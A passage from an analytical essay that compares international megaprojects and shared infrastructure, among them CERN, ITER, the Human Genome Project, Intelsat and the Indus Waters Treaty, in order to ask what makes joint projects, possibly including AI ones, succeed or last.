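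Flyvbjerg and his colleagues have since collected data on many more projects. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* reports that 91.5% of more than 16,000 projects finished over budget, late or both. *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026), a Project Management Institute interview with Flyvbjerg's co-author Alexander Budzier, reports that the database covered more than 22,000 projects in 126 countries by July 2026. Half finished on or under budget, 8% finished both within budget and on time, and about 0.5% met both targets and delivered the promised benefits.

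Whether a project delivers depends heavily on its type. Budzier's *Challenges, Causes, and Cures of Major Projects* gives average cost overruns of 1% for solar power, 16% for roads, 75% for dams, 157% for the Olympics and 238% for nuclear waste storage. Builders of a solar farm repeat one simple unit thousands of times, while builders of a nuclear waste store have few earlier ones to learn from. Most of the grand projects people propose for countries to share also have few precedents.

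Budzier also told the Project Management Institute that most projects spend 3% to 5% of their cost on planning, while the few that meet all their targets spend 20% to 30%. Planning is mostly thinking, so cheap AI could let every project plan as thoroughly as the best ones. Suppose planning is 4% of a project's budget and the project would normally overrun by 60%. Making the planning free would save 4% of the budget, but planning well enough to halve the overrun would save 30%. This assumes that planning makes the best projects succeed. They may instead succeed because a government patient enough to pay for two years of planning is also patient enough to leave the design alone afterwards.

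### Are these figures reliable?

Flyvbjerg attributes cost overruns mainly to optimism and to deliberate understatement by people who want a project approved. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui accept that overruns are common but reject that explanation. In TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, they argue that his early sample of transport projects was unrepresentative, that its data was unreliable, and that it was unclear which estimate he was comparing with the final cost.

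Honest estimates can also produce overruns. Suppose ten proposed railways would each cost 100, and engineers' estimates range from 80 to 120. A government that picks the railway with the lowest estimate will expect to pay about 80 and end up paying 100, an overrun of about 25%, even though the estimates were right on average.

The size of a cost overrun also depends on which estimate it is measured against. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) tracks 292 Swedish road and rail investments through successive national plans. Estimates rose by 28% on average between early and late planning, but final costs were only about 7% above the estimate at the final go-ahead. Most projects changed little, while a minority became far more expensive. Eliasson argues that the main problem is that governments almost never drop a project once it is in the plan, so they have already committed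 themselves by the time they know the cost. A project that several countries have promised each other to build may be even harder to drop.

A project can overrun its budget and still be worth building. The Sydney Opera House cost 1,400% more than planned, yet few Australians would now call it a mistake. The database measures how far projects miss their forecasts, not whether they were worth the money. Most of its projects are roads, railways, buildings and computer systems that one country or company paid for, but science projects seem to do no better at meeting their forecasts. ILC NewsLine's *Cost and cost growth in science megaprojects* (2010), a column for physicists planning a new collider, describes their own field's record on controlling costs as poor.

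### CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was first proposed at a conference in Lausanne in December 1949, and twelve states founded it in 1954. European physicists wanted a machine that their countries could not afford separately, and they wanted their colleagues to stop leaving for the United States. Seifert, in a blog history that Seifert calls partly guesswork, argues that the United States also helped bring CERN about, hoping to draw West Germany back into European science and to slow the spread of nuclear weapons by giving physicists something else to build.

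Hof (2025) notes in *Fusion divided* that CERN's convention limits it to fundamental research with no military applications. The convention also requires CERN to make its results public. Each member pays a share of the budget based on its national income but has one vote in the governing Council, so Germany pays the most and has no more votes than Greece. Members can leave at fairly short notice. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983, and the laboratory kept operating in between.

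In December 1994 CERN's Council approved the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which smashes protons together to study what matter is made of. CERN planned to spend about 2.6 billion Swiss francs on the machine and start it in 2005. In 2001 a review found that it would cost about 480 million francs more, or 18%. CERN cut other research, spread the payments over more years and borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank. The LHC started in September 2008, broke down nine days later because of a faulty electrical connection, and began working properly in late 2009. CERN later put the machine's total cost at about 4.6 billion francs, but that figure includes staff and testing, which the original 2.6 billion left out.

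In 2012 physicists at the LHC announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, the particle they had most wanted to find. CERN had delivered what it promised, about four years late and with a cost overrun that was moderate by the standards of Flyvbjerg's data.

The LHC had a large head start. CERN built it in a 27-kilometre tunnel dug in the 1980s for an earlier collider, and used older accelerators to feed protons into it. Superinteressante's *Comitê oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas do mundo* reports that digging a new tunnel for the LHC's successor, the Future Circular Collider, will take about half the construction budget of that project's first machine, which gives an idea of how much CERN saved by reusing a tunnel for the LHC.

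That successor would be 91 kilometres around and is a harder test of CERN's finances. In May 2026 CERN made it part of the official European strategy for particle physics, but the Council will not take the final decision before 2028, according to in.gr's *Πράσινο φως του CERN για τον διάδοχο του Μεγάλου Επιταχυντή Αδρονίων* (2026). Swissinfo's *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* breaks down the 15 billion francs that the first phase would cost:

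| Source of money | Amount in Swiss francs | Status in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members' contributions | About 7.5 billion | Expected |
| European Union | About 2.7 billion | Hoped for in 2027 |
| Private donors | About 0.8 billion | Pledged |
| Nobody yet | About 4 billion | CERN is looking for donors and non-member states |

Germany supports the collider in principle but objects to paying for it through the EU's budget, and Britain wants to cut its spending on particle physics by 30%. In October, WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) still expected difficult negotiations over the money. CERN scales its members' contributions to their income, which works well for a budget they already pay every year. But that budget covers only half of the collider's cost, and CERN has to persuade contributors one at a time to fund the rest.

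### The Superconducting Super Collider

American physicists designed the Superconducting Super Collider to be almost three times as powerful as the LHC. President Reagan approved it in 1987, and the next year the Department of Energy chose a site south of Dallas, Texas, for its 87-kilometre ring. Illinois had offered a site at Fermilab, a national laboratory whose existing accelerator could have fed the new one. The department had to create everything from scratch in Texas, including the organisation to run the project.

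The estimated cost of the Superconducting Super Collider rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to $8.25 billion by 1991 and more than $11 billion by 1993. Some of the increase was inflation, and some came from a design change. Physicists worried that the beam would be unstable, so they widened the opening in the magnets from four centimetres to five. This was very expensive because the ring needed thousands of magnets.

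The department counted on about $1.7 billion from other countries, but the clearest pledge was $50 million from India. It hoped most for money from Japan, which never committed. By the time American officials seriously asked for contributions, they had already settled the site, the design and the management, and they had sold the machine to Congress as a way to keep the United States ahead in physics. Japan would have been paying for American leadership. European governments had even less reason to contribute, since they were planning the LHC.

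Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel. Canelli (2026) recalls in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* that physicists at Fermilab were still quietly sad about the cancellation when she arrived as a student a few years later.

The International Space Station was also expensive, late and unpopular with people who wanted to cut the deficit. In June 1993 it survived in the House of Representatives by a single vote, and the next day the House voted 280 to 150 against the collider. The station already had agreements with Europe, Canada and Japan, so cancelling it would have broken promises to allies. That probably helped it survive, although it also had contractors in more states than the collider did.

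After the collider's cancellation, many American physicists moved to the LHC, and in 1997 the United States agreed to contribute $531 million to it. China may be following a similar path. According to Swissinfo, it has put off a decision on its own 100-kilometre collider until 2030 and expressed interest in working on CERN's instead.

### ITER

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Cadarache in southern France. It is meant to show that fusing hydrogen nuclei can release far more energy than it takes to heat them. The idea came out of the 1985 summit between Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Seven members signed the agreement to build it in 2006: the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, the United States and Russia. Russia has remained a member since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. As host, the EU pays about 45% of the construction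 cost, and the others pay about 9% each.

Members provide roughly 90% of their contributions in kind, delivering components instead of money. Each government can then spend its fusion budget on companies at home, which makes the budget easier to defend in parliament. Its engineers also learn to build reactor parts, and that knowledge may be worth more than the experiment if fusion ever becomes a business. Members wanted as many of the interesting parts as possible, so they split even single components. Europe and South Korea, for example, split the production of the nine steel sectors of the vacuum vessel, the doughnut-shaped chamber that holds the hot fuel.

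The ITER agreement gives each component a fixed value. A member that promised a magnet gets the same credit whether the magnet costs half or three times that value to make. This protects the other members from paying for that member's mistakes, but it means nobody knows ITER's total cost. And when changing one component would help the whole project, the member building that component has to pay for the change and may refuse.

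ITER's parts all have to fit together to within millimetres. If each of the nine sectors has a 90% chance of arriving on time and in the right shape, the chance that all nine do is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. In public-goods terms, assembling ITER is a weakest-link project, even though its scientific results will be available to all the members.

Several vessel sectors from South Korea had slightly misshapen edges, which made them difficult to weld together. In January 2022 France's nuclear safety authority stopped the welding because of questions about the edges and about shielding. That year engineers also found cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shield, which keeps heat away from the magnets. Traces of chlorine left over from manufacturing had corroded the steel. Workers had to lift a finished section of the reactor back out and replace more than 20 kilometres of pipe.

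A company working under an ordinary contract could also have left chlorine on the pipes, but in-kind contributions made defects harder to prevent and slower to repair, because the central team had not chosen the manufacturers and could not easily take the work elsewhere. An outside assessment in 2013, led by the American research manager William Madia, had already criticised this lack of authority. A new director-general took over in 2015 with more power and a reserve fund to pay for design changes.

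In 2006 ITER's members expected to spend about €5 billion and to switch the fusion reactor on in 2016. Under the schedule its management presented in July 2024, research starts in 2034, and experiments with the fuel that produces substantial fusion energy start in 2039. The delay added about €5 billion to a cost that was already above €20 billion.

Yet ITER has survived its crises. The project continued after the United States left in 1999, and the United States rejoined in 2003. Any member except the EU can now leave, but it still owes its share of the construction.

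AI could check every design change against all the other components overnight. It could also compare scans of a part with the master design before the part leaves the factory, but someone would still need the authority to reject a part that doesn't match.

### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA in 15 years for $3 billion. It announced completion in April 2003, more than two years early, after the United States had spent $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. That would put it among the one in 200 projects that deliver what they promised on time and within budget. But the 2003 sequence left out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the technology of the time couldn't read, and these weren't sequenced until 2022.

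About 20 laboratories in the United States, Britain, Japan, France, Germany and China sequenced the genome without a treaty or a common budget. The main funders were two American government agencies and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. They paid their own laboratories and agreed on who would sequence which part. Five large centres did most of the sequencing. Each laboratory's work was also a kind of in-kind contribution, but a delay at one did not stop the others. If 20 laboratories each had a 90% chance of finishing on time, about 90% of the genome would be ready by the deadline, and the fastest laboratories could take over the rest.

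Laboratories in the Human Genome Project had a reason to withhold their data, because a competitor could use it to publish a discovery or patent a gene first. In Bermuda in February 1996, the project's leaders agreed that everyone would release DNA sequences longer than 1,000 letters, preferably within 24 hours, and leave them in the public domain. Funders made this a condition of their grants. Each laboratory then had less to fear from sharing, because the others had to share too and anyone could check the public database to see whether they had.

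### Did the race with Celera help?

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would read the human genome in three years for about $300 million. It would break the whole genome into small pieces, read them, and use computers to work out their order. The public laboratories first mapped larger pieces, which was slower but made the order easier to work out. Celera planned to sell access to its database.

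Within days, the Wellcome Trust increased its funding so that its laboratory near Cambridge could read a third of the genome instead of a sixth. By that autumn the public project had moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003, and in March 1999 it brought its deadline for a rough draft forward to spring 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000 and published them in February 2001.

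Two of the project's leading scientists, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, had proposed in late 1994 to finish most of the work by 2001, but funders hesitated. The funders then found the money within days of Venter's announcement, which is good evidence that the competition sped things up. But Celera's sister company also released a new generation of sequencing machines in 1998 and 1999 and sold them to both sides. With those machines, the public project would probably have finished before 2005 even if Celera had never existed, so the race accounts for only some of the two years.

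Celera also depended on the project it was racing. It downloaded the public data every day and used them in its own draft, while the public laboratories couldn't freely use Celera's. The economist Heidi Williams later compared genes that Celera sequenced first with genes that were public from the start. She found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development on its genes by 20% to 30%, even though they lasted two years at most.

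In the earlier example of ten countries, a project cheap enough for one country no longer needed the other nine, and everyone could copy the result. Celera shows that a builder who can do a project alone may instead have a reason to charge for the result. Without the Bermuda rules and a public project to apply them, researchers might have had to pay for much of the genome for years. Cheap AI could let a single builder charge for vaccines or reactor designs in the same way, so countries may still want a shared project even when none of them needs help with the cost.

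### Comparing the four

| | LHC at CERN | Superconducting Super Collider | ITER | Human Genome Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | About 20 states with one vote each, and a strong central laboratory | One government, with a vote in Congress every year | Seven members, normally by consensus | A few funders and about 20 laboratories, informally |
| Form of contribution | Mostly cash, scaled to national income | Cash from Washington and Texas | About 90% components | Each funder pays its own laboratories |
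| Is the work easy to divide? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cost of leaving | Loss of a vote and of contracts | Low, as no treaty bound anyone | High, as a member still owes its share of construction | Low, as others could take over |
| Publication of results | Required | Planned | Shared among members, with published papers | Daily and free to all |
| Outcome | About four years late, with a moderate overrun | Cancelled | 18 years late, at several times the cost | Two years early and under budget |

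One explanation that fits all four cases is that it helps to start with an organisation that already works. CERN had a tunnel, older accelerators and decades of experience, and the leading genome laboratories had practised on yeast and a small worm. The American collider and ITER each had to set up a new organisation on an empty site while designing a machine unlike any that existed. Only the CERN and genome projects stayed reasonably close to their budgets.

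The other explanation is that a project is less likely to be cancelled when several parties fund it independently. The three projects that survived all had such funding, and the one that Congress cancelled did not. This explains why projects survive but not whether they stay on schedule, since ITER has seven members and is the furthest behind.

Other popular explanations are less convincing. Competition may have sped up the genome project, but its main effect on the American collider was to give Europe something else to fund. Publishing results quickly was essential to the genome project because those results were what it was meant to deliver. Rapid publication can't explain the outcomes of the other three projects, which were all open to some degree.

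In-kind contributions could explain only ITER's problems. The genome laboratories worked in much the same way without trouble, because their contributions didn't have to fit together like the parts of a reactor. Even the LHC relied on some in-kind contributions. In 2007 a magnet assembly supplied by American and Japanese laboratories failed a pressure test when its supports broke. CERN and Fermilab worked out a repair within weeks, since CERN had the staff and authority to organise it. So in-kind contributions can probably work in a shared project if the work is easy to divide or the central organisation is strong, and ITER had neither advantage.

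A vaccine programme in which each country tests a different candidate would be more like the genome project, and a jointly built power station more like ITER. CERN's head start may have mattered as much as its budget and openness, which are what people who propose a "CERN for AI" usually have in mind.

### What four cases cannot prove

These are only four projects, all of them famous, and it is easy to find patterns in so small a group. If a feature has nothing to do with success and each project has a one-half probability of having it, it will still match all four outcomes one time in 16. Someone who tries ten such features has a 48% chance of finding at least one that matches perfectly. The two explanations above might also match by chance, and they deserve some belief mainly because they make sense for other reasons.

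In 1958 CERN proposed to study fusion with Euratom, the new atomic energy body of six European countries. The plan failed, even though CERN had the same convention, the same Council and many of the same people who made its accelerators a success. Hof describes the disagreements between member states. Britain was far ahead of its neighbours in fusion, which it had researched in secret alongside its hydrogen bomb until that year. France and Italy were behind and wanted to pool their efforts, but British delegates wanted only an informal survey. CERN members outside Euratom blocked the first proposal.

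A study group eventually met. It exchanged reports and helped laboratories avoid duplicating each other's work, but it never led to a joint laboratory. Britain built its own at Culham, near Oxford, and hired the physicist John Adams, who had led the CERN group, as its first director.

Armies and companies had no obvious use for the Higgs boson, so no member of CERN lost much by sharing the discovery. In 1958, fusion looked like a future industry and was close to weapons research, and the leading country saw little reason to give up its advantage.

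## What happened when countries shared infrastructure?

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites, much as Britain had led Europe in fusion, but chose to share them. In 1964 it and its allies founded Intelsat, which owned satellites and sold telephone and television links around the world. Partners come to depend on shared infrastructure every day, unlike a shared laboratory, so one that leaves may be able to cut the others off. India and Pakistan have faced that risk on the Indus since 1960. Two later plans, to build reactors in North Korea and to send Saharan solar power to Europe, collapsed before they delivered any electricity.

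### Why the United States shared its satellites

The United States had little need of foreign money or technology. In 1962 Congress had created a private company, COMSAT, to build a global satellite system "in conjunction and cooperation with" other countries, as COMSAT (1978) recalled. The company raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any other government had signed. European governments thought about threatening to build a rival system, but realised they couldn't.

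*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the advanced-AI research group Forethought, explains the decision mainly by the Cold War. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and the first astronaut, and President Kennedy wanted a quick success. He also wanted developing countries to get their television and telephone links from an American-led system. The telephone company AT&T was planning its own satellites, but they would have flown in lower orbits, needed expensive tracking stations on the ground, and mostly served rich countries. The government preferred satellites that stay above the same point on the Earth, which work with simpler stations.

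The United States could launch satellites alone, but it needed other countries to complete an international telephone network. Those countries had to build ground stations or let Americans build them. They also had to agree on radio frequencies, in an international body where each country had one vote.

Members expected to spend $200 million at first, and each paid a share based on its expected use. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the American share as 61.0%. Forethought gives 60.1%, but the shares in the agreement add up to 100% only with 61.0%. The United States owed $122 million, and Britain, with 8.4%, owed $16.8 million. Members owned the satellites in the same proportions and earned a return from the fees that users paid. If costs rose, no member had to contribute more than its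 share of the original estimate.

Intelsat also avoided one of ITER's problems by giving each contract to the company with the best offer and considering members' shares only when offers were equally good. European firms got less work than they might have liked, but Intelsat did not have to divide the making of each satellite among nineteen governments.

### How the votes worked

Each member had as many votes as its percentage share. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion to make room. The American share could therefore never fall below 61.0 × 0.83, or about 50.6%. (Forethought gives the minimum as 50.5%. A starting share of 60.1% would have allowed it to fall to 49.9%, which is another reason to think that figure is a slip.)

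The United States held more than half the votes, so it could block any decision. It could also win routine votes, although a meeting was valid only if members with another 8.5% attended. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed the support of members with another 12.5%. If there was still no agreement after 60 days, that requirement fell to 8.5% for choosing the first global satellites and for the budgets, contracts and launches needed to get the system running. It stayed at 12.5% for other important decisions, such as user fees and ground station standards.

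| Allies voting with the United States | Their combined votes | Enough at first (12.5%)? | Enough after 60 days (8.5%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8.4% | No | No |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5% | No | Yes |
| France and West Germany | 12.2% | No | Yes |
| Britain and France | 14.5% | Yes | Yes |

The United States had insisted on bringing Canada, Australia and Japan into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe, and the lower requirement equalled those three countries' combined share. A united Europe could therefore delay a launch or a contract for 60 days but not stop it, though it could block a decision on fees indefinitely. No single ally had a veto, and Britain, France and West Germany together lacked the votes to block a decision that everyone else supported.

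Once new members held their full 17%, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan would fall to about 7.1%, and the United States would need at least one more supporter. In practice, members agreed unanimously on most decisions, according to Forethought. The voting rules probably still affected those agreements, because members knew how a vote would go.

An Intelsat member could leave with three months' notice, once it had paid what it owed and settled its part of contracts already signed. The others could take over a small country's share if it left, but if the United States had left, they would have lost the system's manager and their only rockets, since Europe didn't have its own launcher until 1979. From 1965 the American government also refused to launch communications satellites outside Intelsat, which for years kept its allies from building an alternative.

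### How Intelsat ended

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. U.S. allies had accepted an American majority partly because it was temporary. The 1964 agreement required members to start work on permanent terms by 1969, and everyone expected Europe to be in a stronger position by then.

The permanent agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, whatever the country's share of use, and ended COMSAT's role as manager by 1979. It also allowed regional systems. The United States had traded later influence for a fast start and control over the first big decisions, especially the choice of orbit.

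Competition gradually made Intelsat less necessary. Countries launched their own satellites in the 1970s, and a European system followed in the 1980s. President Reagan opened the international market to American competitors in 1984, and the first fibre-optic cable crossed the Atlantic in 1988. Intelsat had to cut its prices in rich countries to keep customers, and poor countries got the lower prices too because Intelsat's rules barred it from charging them more. Rich members had less reason to support this arrangement after the Cold War ended, and in 2001 they turned Intelsat into a private company.

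The Soviet Union never joined Intelsat and set up its own network, Intersputnik, which stayed small. Anyone who proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" can therefore fairly cite Intelsat as good evidence that a leading country will share a valuable technology with its allies, but not as evidence about rivals.

### The Indus Waters Treaty

India and Pakistan were rivals from the start. When British India was divided in 1947, the new border cut across the rivers and canals of the Indus basin, leaving India upstream. In April 1948, India shut off water to some Pakistani canals for about a month. The World Bank began mediating in 1952, and the two countries signed a treaty in September 1960.

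India and Pakistan divided the rivers of the Indus basin instead of managing them together. India got the three eastern rivers, and Pakistan got most of the water in the three western ones, about 80% of the basin's total. India could build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers, but only within strict limits on how much water the plants stored.

Many Pakistani farms had used water from the eastern rivers, so Pakistan needed canals to bring them water from the west, and dams to store it. Dawn's *Indus Waters Treaty signed* reported at the time that donors had set up a fund of about $900 million for this work. India agreed to pay £62 million, about a fifth of the total, and to keep supplying the farms during a ten-year transition. The rest came mainly from the World Bank, the United States and five other Western countries. Pakistan acknowledged in the fund agreement, published by the Australian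 Government (1960), that the promise of money had influenced its decision to sign the treaty. The work cost more than planned, and United Nations treaty records show that the donors signed a supplementary agreement in 1964.

India and Pakistan kept to the Indus Waters Treaty through three wars, but it required little of them once the canals were finished. Neither needed the other's money or staff. They mainly had to exchange river data, send officials to regular meetings and, in India's case, not build certain dams.

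Leaving the Indus Waters Treaty would affect India and Pakistan very differently. The western rivers water about 80% of Pakistan's irrigated farmland, and India controls them upstream. Pakistan has no river it could cut off in return. It can object to Indian dams and delay them, or threaten war.

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day, India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" gave up support for cross-border terrorism. The two countries fought for four days in May. Pakistan has said it would treat any attempt to hold back its water as an act of war (Latif, 2026, *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan*).

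Pakistan took the suspension to a Court of Arbitration in The Hague. On 31 August 2026 the court ruled unanimously that the treaty was still fully in force. It found that the treaty doesn't let one country suspend or end it alone, and it rejected every justification India had given publicly, including terrorism and climate change, according to The Indian Express' *India must uphold Indus Waters Treaty, international court rules*. It also limited construction at Ratle, an Indian hydroelectric plant, until 90 days after a neutral expert rules on the design, which should happen by July 2027.

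India rejected the ruling and has never taken part in the court's proceedings. Its objection goes back several years. The treaty sends technical questions to a neutral expert and legal disputes to a court, but in 2022 the World Bank appointed both for the same two dams. Khan (2026) notes in *The river in between* that the bank itself warned that running both processes at once would cause practical and legal problems. By October 2026 India's terms for restoring the treaty had not changed.

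India cannot stop the rivers from flowing into Pakistan, because it lacks the dams to hold that much water. Large-scale storage or diversion is still years away (Vatsa, *India-Pakistan Water Row*, 2026). So far Pakistan has mainly lost reliable information about the rivers and a say in what India builds. But India has started to expand reservoirs and is pursuing a tunnel that would take water from the Chenab, one of Pakistan's rivers, to the Beas, one of India's. Pakistan has accused India of trying to "weaponise water" with such projects (Prokerala, *Indus Water Treaty remains in abeyance over Pakistan's support for cross-border terrorism*, 2026).

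Cheap AI could forecast floods and work out how to run the dams so that both countries get more from the same water. It could also help India design the tunnel.

### Two reactors for North Korea

In 1994 the United States and North Korea came close to war over a small reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium North Korea could use in bombs. In October they signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze the reactor and two larger ones it was building, and let international inspectors check that they stayed frozen. In return, the United States promised to arrange for two modern reactors, which are harder to use for weapons, by a target date of 2003. Until the first one was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year.

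The United States, South Korea and Japan set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) in 1995 to carry this out, and the European Union joined its board in 1997. They expected the reactors to cost about $4.6 billion. South Korea promised to pay 70% of that and Japan about $1 billion, while the United States paid for much of the oil.

The project was soon behind schedule. The funders took years to settle their shares, and each crisis stopped work. In 1996 a North Korean submarine carrying commandos ran aground in South Korea. In 1998 North Korea fired a rocket over Japan, and Japan then froze its contribution for several weeks. KEDO poured the first concrete for a reactor only in August 2002.

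Two months later American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another way to make a bomb. KEDO stopped its oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted Yongbyon and announced it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. KEDO halted construction in 2003 and cancelled the project in 2006, with about a third of the work done. It had spent roughly $1.5 billion on the reactors, most of it South Korean money. North Korea kept the cranes and vehicles left on the site. It tested its first nuclear weapon that October.

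The project was fragile because North Korea had to satisfy inspectors about its past nuclear work before KEDO delivered the most important reactor parts. This created a commitment problem on both sides, since North Korea feared giving up its secrets and then getting nothing, while the funders feared finishing the reactors for a government that still had a weapons programme. Even finished reactors might have stood idle, because North Korea's electricity grid was too weak to run them safely and nobody had agreed to pay for a new one.

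KEDO failed completely at supplying electricity but did better at delaying a bomb. Yongbyon produced no new plutonium for eight years, and North Korea never finished the two larger reactors. The funders cared far more about the freeze than about North Korea's electricity, so they got part of what they paid for.

### Desertec

Desertec grew out of a calculation by the German physicist Gerhard Knies that the world's deserts receive more energy from the sun in six hours than humanity uses in a year. The plan was to build solar power stations across North Africa and the Middle East and send some of the electricity to Europe through cables under the Mediterranean. Studies by Germany's aerospace centre suggested this could supply about 15% of Europe's electricity by 2050, at a cost of around €400 billion.

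In 2009 a group of mostly German companies, including Siemens, Deutsche Bank, E.ON and the insurer Munich Re, formed a consortium to prepare for the project. They paid for studies and lobbying but not for power stations. They hoped governments would guarantee a price for the electricity, but none did so on the scale they needed.

The consortium's first project was to be a solar plant in Morocco that would export power through Spain. In 2012 Spain declined to sign the agreement. It was in a deep financial crisis and already had more power stations than it needed, and the existing cables under the Strait of Gibraltar mostly carried Spanish electricity south to Morocco. Siemens left the consortium that year as it gave up its solar business, and Bosch left too. By the end of 2014 the consortium had only three shareholders and had become a consultancy.

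Cheaper solar panels helped to end the Desertec plan. A panel in the Sahara produces roughly twice as much electricity as one in Germany. Suppose a unit of solar electricity costs 30 cents to produce in Germany and 15 cents in the desert, and the cables add 4 cents. Imported power then costs 19 cents, a saving of 11. If panels become 80% cheaper, production costs fall to 6 cents in Germany and 3 cents in the desert. The cables still add 4 cents, so imported power now costs 7 cents, 1 cent more than German power. These costs are invented, but panel prices did fall about that much in the years around Desertec's launch. Its planners had mostly wanted to use mirrors that heat a fluid, which have the advantage of storing heat to generate electricity at night, but the mirrors got cheaper much more slowly than panels.

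Some critics feared that North African governments would use the cables to blackmail Europe. Others thought Europe was taking African resources again. The first fear was probably exaggerated, because unsold solar power is lost for good, while a country that cuts off gas can sell it later. Neither side ever depended on the cables, so the companies could leave without harming anyone but themselves. Morocco built its solar plant anyway, with loans from development banks, and uses the electricity at home.

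### What kept the partners in

Intelsat's members may have stayed because they used the service every day, had no cheaper alternative for years, and knew they could renegotiate the early terms.

| | Did the partners use the service daily? | Was there a cheaper alternative? | Could they renegotiate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Yes, including the United States | Not at first, but later satellites and cables | Yes, with a deadline set in advance |
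| Indus Waters Treaty | Pakistan does, but India can use its own rivers without Pakistan | Not for Pakistan | Only if both agreed |
| KEDO | North Korea used the oil, but the funders used nothing | Coal-fired power stations, for electricity alone | Only if both sides agreed |
| Desertec | There was never any service | Solar and wind power in Europe | There were no binding terms |

Daily use fits all four cases if we consider which partners used the service. Pakistan still wants the Indus treaty, but India can manage without it and suspended it. KEDO's funders could stop the oil without any of their own citizens losing power. The United States, Intelsat's largest user, stayed in for decades. **A partner that only provides a service can leave much more easily than one that also relies on it.** A shared network for outbreak warnings would do well by this test if every member needed the others'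 reports, while a vaccine programme that rich countries fund for poor ones would do worse.

Whether members had a cheaper alternative explains well what happened to Intelsat and Desertec. Members of Intelsat drifted away as other systems improved, and Desertec's backers left once power at home looked like a better investment. It explains less about India and North Korea. India suspended the treaty for reasons other than finding cheaper water, and North Korea's alternative to the reactors was a bomb, whose value to it didn't depend on the price of electricity. Still, the lack of a cheaper alternative is the feature that cheap AI threatens most, as in the earlier example of the ten countries.

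The evidence for renegotiation is weaker. Intelsat's members set a deadline for new talks before they launched their first satellite, which made the lopsided terms acceptable and probably kept Europe from holding out for a better deal in 1964. But the Indus treaty lasted 65 years without any change to how it divided the water, so partners can stay for a long time without new terms. The lack of an agreed way to update the treaty may have done harm later. India formally asked to renegotiate in 2023, more than 60 years after signing, and again in 2024, citing population growth, its need for clean energy and terrorism, but Pakistan didn't agree to reopen the treaty.

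## Does working together make rivals less hostile?

Indian and Pakistani water officials met regularly under the Indus treaty for more than 60 years, but their countries still fought several times. This counts against the claim that shared projects improve relations. However, the treaty kept the two sides largely apart, and closer cooperation might do more.

### From coal and steel to a common loyalty

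David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political thinker, set out the classic version of this idea in his 1943 book *A Working Peace System*. He doubted that states would surrender their sovereignty to a world government, but he thought they might hand over jobs such as running railways or controlling disease, one at a time. An international agency would do each job across whatever area it required. As people came to rely on these agencies, they would care less about borders. Political scientists call this theory functionalism, and *David Mitrany and South-East Europe* credits it with influencing both European integration and the specialised agencies of the United Nations.

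*Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?*, a French reassessment of Mitrany, argues that he relied too much on common needs and implied that experts could settle political conflicts by debating them. Theiler (2022), in *International functionalism and democracy*, adds that Mitrany made no provision for democracy in his agencies. This is a problem for a theory about loyalty, because a farmer may be glad that a foreign agency has wiped out a cattle disease and still feel no loyalty to the people who run it, especially if he has no say in who they are.

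The American political scientist Ernst Haas brought politics back into the theory in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958). He defined integration as a process in which political actors "shift their loyalties, expectations and political activities toward a new centre" (quoted in Niemann and Schmitter 2009). Haas thought this happened through spillover, where sharing one part of the economy creates problems that the partners can solve only by sharing another. For example, a common market in steel works badly if each country's railways charge more to carry foreign steel, so the partners soon need common rules on freight. Companies, unions and officials who gained from the first step then lobby for the next.

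Haas based this on the European Coal and Steel Community. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under one authority, which he said would make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". The Community began work in 1952 with France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg as members. Armies needed steel, which took coal to make, so a government would have had trouble rearming without its partners noticing. The Community therefore eased a commitment problem even before anyone's feelings changed, because France could let German industry recover without relying only on Germany's word about how it would use the steel.

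Some spillover followed when the same six countries set up the European Economic Community and Euratom in 1958. But the French parliament had rejected a joint European army in 1954, and in 1959 the governments refused to give the Coal and Steel Community emergency powers to deal with a glut of coal. In 1965 President de Gaulle kept French ministers away from meetings for about half a year, partly to stop other countries from outvoting France. Haas lost much of his confidence in his theory in the 1970s. Rosamond, in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies*, thinks the theory allowed for more change than critics usually admit.

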